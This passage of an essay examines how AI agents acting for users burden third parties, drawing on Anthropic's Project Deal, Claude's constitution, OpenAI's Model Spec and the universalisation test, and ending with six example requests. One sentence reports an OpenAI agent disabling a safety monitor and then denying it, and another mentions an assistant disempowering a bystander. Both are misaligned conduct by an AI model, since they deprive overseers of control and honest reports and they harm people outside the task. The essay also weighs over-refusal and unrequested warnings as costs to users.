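Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents in a real market, although they traded goods rather than permission to make noise or pollute. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

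The researchers also ran parallel versions of the market. In two of them, they randomly assigned each person an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

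The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus.

This weakens one of Krier's replies, that competition will protect users because they will abandon agents that serve them badly. People can't do that if they don't know their agent is bad. His other reply is that good agents will become cheap, as smartphones did, and that governments could give poorer people vouchers for them. That would help if everyone's agent became about equally good, but it would help less if the rich could always pay for a better one.

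In the party example, a stronger agent changes only how the neighbours and the host divide the gain of 20. The neighbours might together pay 98 instead of 82, still less than the 100 they would lose from the noise. The danger is greater if the agent misunderstands its user. One participant in Anthropic's trial ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. An agent that mistakenly sold his right to a quiet night would do more lasting damage, especially if the sale covered the whole year.

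### Harms that nobody can negotiate over

Bargaining depends on knowing who causes a harm and who suffers it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people can be made to take account of a harm only if someone can trace it to them. It recommends keeping a record that links each agent's actions to the decisions behind them.

Such a record would show who sent a 4,000-page application to a German social court, but not whom it harmed. The delay it causes might affect someone who has not yet lost their benefits and so has no reason to negotiate. The court also could not accept payment for reading the application less carefully, because the law requires a judge to consider it.

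Payment after the event also fails when the harm is too large. Suppose someone with savings of £50,000 wants to release a program that has a one in a thousand chance of doing £1 billion of damage. The expected harm is £1 million, but their expected payment is at most £50, because they can't pay more than they own. And compensation can't help people who have died. Krier would have the state prohibit acts that could cause a catastrophe, whatever anyone offered to pay.

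Parking spaces and restaurant tables are much more suitable for agents to bargain over. The people who want them are easy to identify, each space or table already has an owner, and the harm from a bad deal lasts only an evening.

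## What an assistant should refuse, flag or build differently

AI agents can negotiate with each other for their users, for example over the price of a parking space, but they don't represent other people their actions affect, such as a patient who finds a clinic fully booked. When no price, quota or law limits what a user does, the user's request to an assistant may be the last chance to reduce the harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents describing how they want their models to treat people outside the conversation.

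### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and judgement that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients ask for but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

A contractor can look up how close a chimney may stand to a neighbour's window, because officials have set a limit and neighbours had a chance to object to it. Hardly any such rules exist for how long a complaint may be or how many jobs a person may apply for in one night, so in these cases Claude has to weigh the harms and benefits itself.

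Askell and colleagues list what Claude should consider, including how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, whether those people consented, whether Claude causes the harm directly, and whether the user could easily have managed without Claude. They hold Claude to a higher standard when it does something nobody asked for. In their example, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. By the same reasoning, an agent that is asked to chase a refund and copies in 40 regulators unprompted is more at fault than one whose user told it to copy them in.

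These factors work better for one large harm than for many small ones. An unnecessarily long complaint might take up ten minutes of a clerk's time, which is a mild harm to one person, so the letter is probably worth writing. If Claude judges each letter separately, it will reach the same answer even when 10,000 other letters are already waiting.

One passage in the constitution nearly addresses this. Askell and colleagues point out that Claude's replies are more like policies than individual choices, because so many people write to it. They suggest imagining 1,000 people asking which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Most of them are probably curious or careful, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer. But some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use its help to hurt others.

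As described, this exercise is about the share of senders who might do harm. Suppose instead that 1,000 patients each ask for a program that checks a clinic's booking page for cancelled appointments every ten seconds. None of them means any harm. Together, their programs load the page 100 times a second, and if the clinic's server can handle only 50, nobody can book anything. Claude would have to ask what happens when all 1,000 programs work as intended, because looking for bad senders would not reveal this problem.

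If the programs checked every ten minutes, together they would load the page less than twice a second. Each patient would hear about a cancellation roughly five minutes later on average, and the assistant would only have to change one number in the code.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. That version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attending to the people affected and following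 relevant social and professional norms.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), compares OpenAI's revised guidelines for AI behavior with the previous version, from August. The model now needs explicit and specific permission before causing side effects that harm other people more than social norms allow. For example, if a user asks for a restaurant table on Friday, an agent could book tables at six restaurants and cancel five that afternoon. This is bad manners, and the other five restaurants may each lose a customer, so the agent would have to ask first.

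However, the agent would ask its user, not the restaurants. OpenAI has also moved the rule from the Root level to the User level. According to an earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), users can override a User rule if they do so explicitly, but nobody can override a Root rule in a conversation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the move, but also reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it changes nothing in practice.

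The rule may not apply when the burden comes directly from what the user asked for. If a user asks an assistant to send 500 letters to one council, the council's extra work is a direct result of the request, not a side effect the assistant added.

OpenAI leaves so much to users because it doesn't want its models to autonomously pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

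The model may still mention a problem. Mowshowitz quotes a passage that lets GPT raise consequences the user has overlooked, provided it doesn't replace the user's decision with its own. 日本時事新聞 describes a user who once asked for help with impulsive orders of sweet food and now wants a chocolate fondant. GPT should ask whether the user means to make an exception, rather than order it immediately or refuse. A similar question would suit someone about to send 500 letters, but users have less reason to reconsider when the burden falls on somebody else.

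Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. OpenAI also admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec yet. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that only a week earlier the company had reported a case in which an OpenAI agent took out a safety monitor and later denied it.

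### The universalisation test

The universalisation test judges an action by what would happen if everyone with the same reason to take it did so. One person cutting across a lawn does no visible damage, but if everyone in a hurry does it, the grass dies.

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), the psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues studied whether people reason this way. In one story, a new kind of hook lets people catch more fish, but the fish will die out if too many people use it. Participants found it less acceptable for one person to use the hook when many others wanted to use it too, even though none of them used it. Children showed a similar pattern.

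Levine and colleagues count only the people who want to act. This avoids a well-known problem with the test, which otherwise seems to forbid becoming a dentist, because if everyone did so nobody would grow food. Let *W*(*k*) be everyone's total welfare when *k* people act, and let *m* be the number who would like to act. The action passes if *W*(*m*) is at least as high as *W*(0). When *m* is 1,000, the program that checks every ten seconds fails and the one that checks every ten minutes passes.

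The question "What if everyone did this?" is hypothetical for a person but closer to a prediction for an assistant. One walker who stays off the grass has no control over the others, whereas a model that writes a program for one patient will usually write the same program for every patient who asks in the same way.

These experiments show how people judge, but not whether those judgements are right. One weakness of the test is that its result depends on how one describes the action. Thousands of people may want "a program that checks a booking page", but perhaps only three want one for a particular clinic in a small town. Another is that the test can forbid something that would be useful in moderation. If 100 people want to visit a bar with room for 60, the test rules out going because the bar would be overcrowded if they all went, but an empty bar would be no better. The test works better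 when applied to a rule, such as taking turns, than to the action itself.

A more serious problem is that the test treats capacity as fixed. If every German with a wrong benefit decision objected at once, the jobcentres might not cope, so each objection could fail the test. But it would be perverse to tell people not to claim money they are owed just because the office has made more mistakes than it can correct.

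The test also doesn't help when one act is enough to do the damage. A person who believes that releasing a few rabbits is harmless will probably believe the same of a thousand releases, so universalising the action doesn't correct their estimate of the harm.

There is some evidence that the test can improve how AI models behave. Piatti and colleagues tried it in GovSim, a simulation of agents that share a lake. They added a sentence to each agent's prompt explaining what would happen if everyone caught more than a certain number of fish, and the fish stock lasted significantly longer. But the researchers had worked out the safe catch and given it to the agents. An assistant that books a clinic appointment usually doesn't know how many appointments are available or how many other people want one.

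Other tests reveal little about how assistants treat bystanders in ordinary work. The 2025 grid experiment in which an assistant disempowered a bystander used a small program trained for the purpose, not a language model. In March 2026 OpenAI released scenarios for measuring how well its models follow the Model Spec. They cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples, so a good overall score would not show that a model notices when a harmless-looking request will take up hours of a stranger's time.

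The company behind an assistant has more information than the assistant does in any one conversation. Askell and colleagues mention that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions and turn them into specific guidelines for Claude. If 40,000 users asked for help with the same court's forms in one month, Anthropic could tell Claude which documents the court needs and how long an application should be. But to find such patterns, Anthropic has to monitor some of what users do, which reduces their privacy.

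### Whom should an assistant serve?

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that an agent should act exclusively in its user's interests. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both sides. They worry most that large technology companies will supply agents that seem to represent the user but serve the company. The same methods that make a model safe could then let the company block people's actions in advance, whether or not its rules are legitimate. They want people to be able to run agents on their own computers or in an encrypted private cloud.

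Their argument is most persuasive when the user faces a powerful opponent. An airline that has refused to pay compensation has lawyers and probably agents of its own, and none of them try to save the passenger time. If the passenger's assistant writes a weaker letter to spare the airline's clerk, it doesn't fully represent the passenger. The airline chose how many clerks to employ, and could have paid without waiting for a letter.

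But lawyers also owe duties to the court. They may not lie to a judge, and a court can punish them for bringing baseless claims. Kapoor and colleagues also call for open safety standards, so a loyal agent in their sense could still follow rules that bind every agent. Their proposal does less for people who aren't party to a dispute. If the passenger and the airline each have an agent, neither agent represents the next passenger in the queue.

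An assistant that gives some weight to third parties can often prevent a harm more easily than anyone else. In the clinic example, the clinic would have to buy a bigger server or pay someone to block the programs, while the assistant only has to choose a longer interval. The user may not realise there is a problem, because sending an agent doesn't let them see who is waiting behind them, as they could when queuing at a counter. Telling them may be enough, since many would happily accept a five-minute delay so that others can use the site.

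This approach depends on the assistant's judgement of what other people need, which will sometimes be wrong. The clinic might have an excellent server and want patients to fill cancelled appointments within seconds. An assistant that slowed its programs to protect the clinic would then waste appointments.

The third view is that institutions should set the limits. A clinic knows how many appointments it has and how many patients need them, and a public body has to answer to the people it serves. An institution's limits also apply whatever tool people use. arXiv's cap, for example, is the same for an author who uses Claude, GPT or no AI at all. OpenAI's reluctance to decide what is good for society supports this view, since a legislature or a court has a better claim than a company to make such decisions.

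Institutions act slowly. Congress passed the BOTS Act decades after people began reselling tickets for profit, and German ministers were still discussing a court fee after the number of urgent cases had doubled. Their quickest responses, such as fees and caps, also tend to be blunt.

The three views often agree when a legitimate institution has already set a limit. A contractor follows the safety code, a lawyer follows the rules of the court, and anyone who wants institutions to decide will respect what they have decided. But not every rule deserves this respect; for example, an online shop that bans all agents except its own may be protecting its advertising income. The harder disagreement is about what an assistant should do when nobody has set a limit.

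When a task would burden other people, the assistant could first look for a way to do it that burdens them less and gives the user nearly as much. If there isn't one, it could briefly explain the burden and let the user decide. It could reserve refusal for severe or irreversible harm and for requests meant to deceive the people who have to deal with them. A loyal advocate for the user could accept most of this, because users would still get almost everything they asked for.

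### What refusal can achieve

A user whose assistant refuses can try another one. Suppose ten companies offer capable models, and each model has an 80% chance of refusing a particular request, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will help is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. This is the unilateralist's curse with companies in place of people. People can also download some models and run them without any company's supervision.

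Refusal does more to prevent harms that build up across many users than harms that one user can cause alone. If a model with 40% of all users refuses to build booking bots, and half of the people it refuses get one elsewhere, the number of bots falls by 20%. That could be enough to keep an overloaded website running. The same refusal would achieve much less if one bot could do all the damage, because the person who wants it most will keep looking, and harms of this kind include some of the worst. Refusal can still delay that person, who may begin to doubt the plan after having to explain it to a second or third assistant. A company also has a reason not to take part in serious harm even if it expects somebody else to help.

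Building a less harmful version avoids much of this difficulty. Someone who gets a working program that checks every ten minutes has much less reason to switch to another model than someone who is refused.

Refusal also makes it hard again for people to act, mainly those who can't afford a lawyer. Askell and colleagues count failing to support people who are seeking important resources as a direct downside, and say that Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

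Warnings take time to read. If an assistant adds a sentence about overworked officials to a million letters, and each user spends five seconds reading it, they lose about 1,400 hours in total. People also learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. Both companies discourage preaching. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the Model Spec warns against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. A warning is more useful when it is rare and tells the user something new, such as that the office charges for large requests or that 20 identical letters will receive one reply.

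A further objection is that a few companies would gain a veto over what everyone else may do. If three assistants wrote most of the complaints in a country, a rule in one of them could determine whose grievances an ombudsman heard. A mistake in that rule would affect all of the assistant's users. The companies also have their own interests. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid legal and reputational harm to Anthropic, but warn it not to favour the company when deciding how to help users. If an assistant refused to help with 50 complaints about an AI company, an outsider might find it hard to tell whether it did so to limit officials' workload or to protect the company.

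Publishing the rules helps because people can then criticise them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this. OpenAI also invites comments on the Model Spec, though it says its own staff approve the final text. The veto is less worrying if refusals are few and specific and the assistant is open about them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to make clear when it isn't helping fully, instead of quietly doing a worse job. The user can then look for help elsewhere, which makes refusal a weaker safeguard but also limits the company's power.

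### Six requests

Five questions summarize these considerations. What would happen if everyone with the same reason took this action? Who bears the burden? Can anyone reverse it? Does the action hide how much one person is doing, or who is doing it? Was the effort it used to take a fair way to limit it?

The table applies them to six requests. "Build with limits" means doing the task in a way that burdens others less, and "flag" means explaining a burden on others and letting the user decide. The verdicts are judgements about typical cases, and different facts would change several of them.

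| Request | If everyone did it | Who pays | Reversible? | Hides volume or identity? | Was effort a fair filter? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complaint letter | More work, but more mistakes corrected | The office that receives it | Mostly | No | No | Build |
| 500 records requests to one council | The office stops coping | Taxpayers and other requesters | Partly, since lost time is gone | Only if sent under several names | Partly | Build with limits |
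| A bot that buys tickets through many accounts | Same number of seats, more money spent | Other fans | Rarely | Yes | Partly | Refuse |
| 300 automatic job applications | Employers learn less from each one | Recruiters and other applicants | Mostly | It can exaggerate interest | Partly | Flag |
| Code submitted without anyone reading it | Reviewers fall behind or leave | Volunteers | Usually | Often | Largely | Build with limits |
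| Releasing a foreign species | One release may be enough | Anyone who lives there, and wildlife | No | Not necessarily | Crude but useful | Refuse |

A tenant whose landlord has ignored a leaking roof for three months asks an assistant for a letter to the housing ombudsman. If every tenant with a leaking roof wrote, the ombudsman would have more work, but handling such complaints is the ombudsman's job. The assistant should write the letter without asking the tenant to consider the ombudsman's workload.

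The assistant should still write the tenant's letter well. If a thousand tenants send letters that take ten minutes to read instead of one minute, officials spend an extra 150 hours reading. A page with the dates, the landlord's replies and the repair the tenant wants is also more likely to succeed than ten pages of doubtful legal argument. The tenant's interests and the officials' are nearly the same here, so even an advocate loyal only to the tenant would keep the letter short.

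An assistant can reasonably help a journalist send a records request to 500 councils asking how much they spend on road repairs, because each council gets one small task. Helping to send 500 different requests to one council is harder to justify. If each takes an official three hours, the total is 1,500 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work, and everyone else who wants a document has to wait.

The assistant could first search for records the council has already published, then combine the remaining questions into a few precise requests. This may also serve the journalist better, since officials are more likely to answer five clear questions than 500 overlapping ones. If the journalist still wants to send more, the assistant could spread them out over time and file them all under the journalist's own name.

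Sending requests under invented names gets around the defences that institutions have against heavy users. In Britain, for instance, a public authority may add together the costs of one person's similar freedom of information requests when it decides whether they are too expensive to answer. A council can't apply that rule if an assistant sends the requests under 50 invented names. The assistant can refuse to do this even if it doesn't know how much work the council can handle, and leave the council and the law to set the limit.

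The verdict would also change if the user said the aim was to keep the council's staff too busy to do anything else. The requests would then be a means of causing harm, and the assistant should refuse.

A fan who has missed three concerts asks for a bot that will open 30 accounts and buy tickets as soon as they go on sale. The assistant should refuse to write it, because the extra accounts exist to make one buyer look like 30, and using them to get around a purchase limit can break American law.

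The fan can fairly complain that professional brokers already have bots and that refusing to build one for a fan does nothing to stop them, but 30 more accounts would take most of their tickets from other fans. The assistant can offer a program that announces new dates, enters official lotteries once in the fan's own name, and checks for returned tickets at a reasonable interval. A bot that buys one ticket through one account is harder to judge. It hides nothing, but it still speeds up a race that wastes money if everyone joins, so whether to build it should depend largely on whether the seller allows it.

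Suppose 100 people are looking for work and there are 100 jobs. If each person applies for ten, employers receive 1,000 applications. If everyone uses an agent to apply for every job, employers receive 10,000, but there are still only 100 jobs. Anyone who stops may lose out to the others, so an assistant that refuses to send the applications may hurt its user's chances without solving the problem.

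Flagging suits this case better. The assistant might explain that many generic applications could bring fewer interviews than a few careful ones, and offer to find the 15 jobs that fit best. It could ask why each job appeals to the user and use the answers in the letters. If the user still wants to apply for 300, the assistant can help, but it shouldn't claim qualifications the user lacks or tell every company that it is the user's first choice. Someone who must apply for a fixed number of jobs each week to keep their benefits has a good reason to send many applications, and the rule is to blame for the wasted ones.

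The user benefits from knowing, which is a reason to give the warning even though a loyal advocate might skip it and send the applications. An appeal to spare recruiters would give a desperate applicant no reason to send fewer.

**Unreviewed code.** A student wants an agent to find bugs in 30 open-source projects overnight and submit one fix to each, to make the student's profile look impressive. If a maintainer needs an hour to review each fix, the student will have used 30 hours of volunteers' time. If thousands of students do this, some maintainers will stop accepting outside contributions.

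The effort of writing code was a better filter than the effort of writing a complaint, because it usually gave the contributor some understanding of the program. An assistant could preserve some of that understanding by preparing one fix, running the project's tests, explaining each change, and waiting for the student to read it before submitting. It should also check the project's rules. If they require people to disclose AI help, the assistant should disclose it in the submission. If they ban AI-written code, the assistant shouldn't disguise its work as the student's, though it can still teach the student how the program works.

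The limits should be looser for someone with a real problem to report. A hospital technician who finds a bug that corrupts patients' records may not understand the fix, but the maintainers will want to know. The assistant can help the technician explain clearly what happened and admit what they don't know.

**An irreversible release.** A gardener has read that a foreign beetle eats the weed choking the local river, and wants an agent to order 500 beetles and plan where to release them. The gardener means well and may be right. But if the beetles also eat crops, nobody will be able to collect them again, and people along the whole river will suffer the damage.

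The universalisation test adds little here, because the first release may decide the outcome. Reversibility matters more. Suppose the beetles would bring benefits worth £1 million a year but have a 5% chance of causing £100 million of lasting damage. Delaying a year for a proper study costs at most £1 million, while releasing them now carries £5 million of expected damage. The study is worth waiting for even if it has only a fair chance of detecting the danger. The principle of conformity gives another reason for caution, since other people could have released the beetles and have chosen not to.

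The assistant should refuse to order the beetles or plan the release. It can look up whether the environment agency has studied the beetles, help the gardener apply for a licence, or organise volunteers to pull up the weed by hand. If a licensed research team asks for help planning the same release, the assistant could reasonably agree, because people with relevant knowledge and responsibility have examined the risk, though their review doesn't guarantee safety. In 1935 scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry released cane toads to eat the beetles damaging the crop. The toads did little to control the beetles and have been spreading across Australia ever since.
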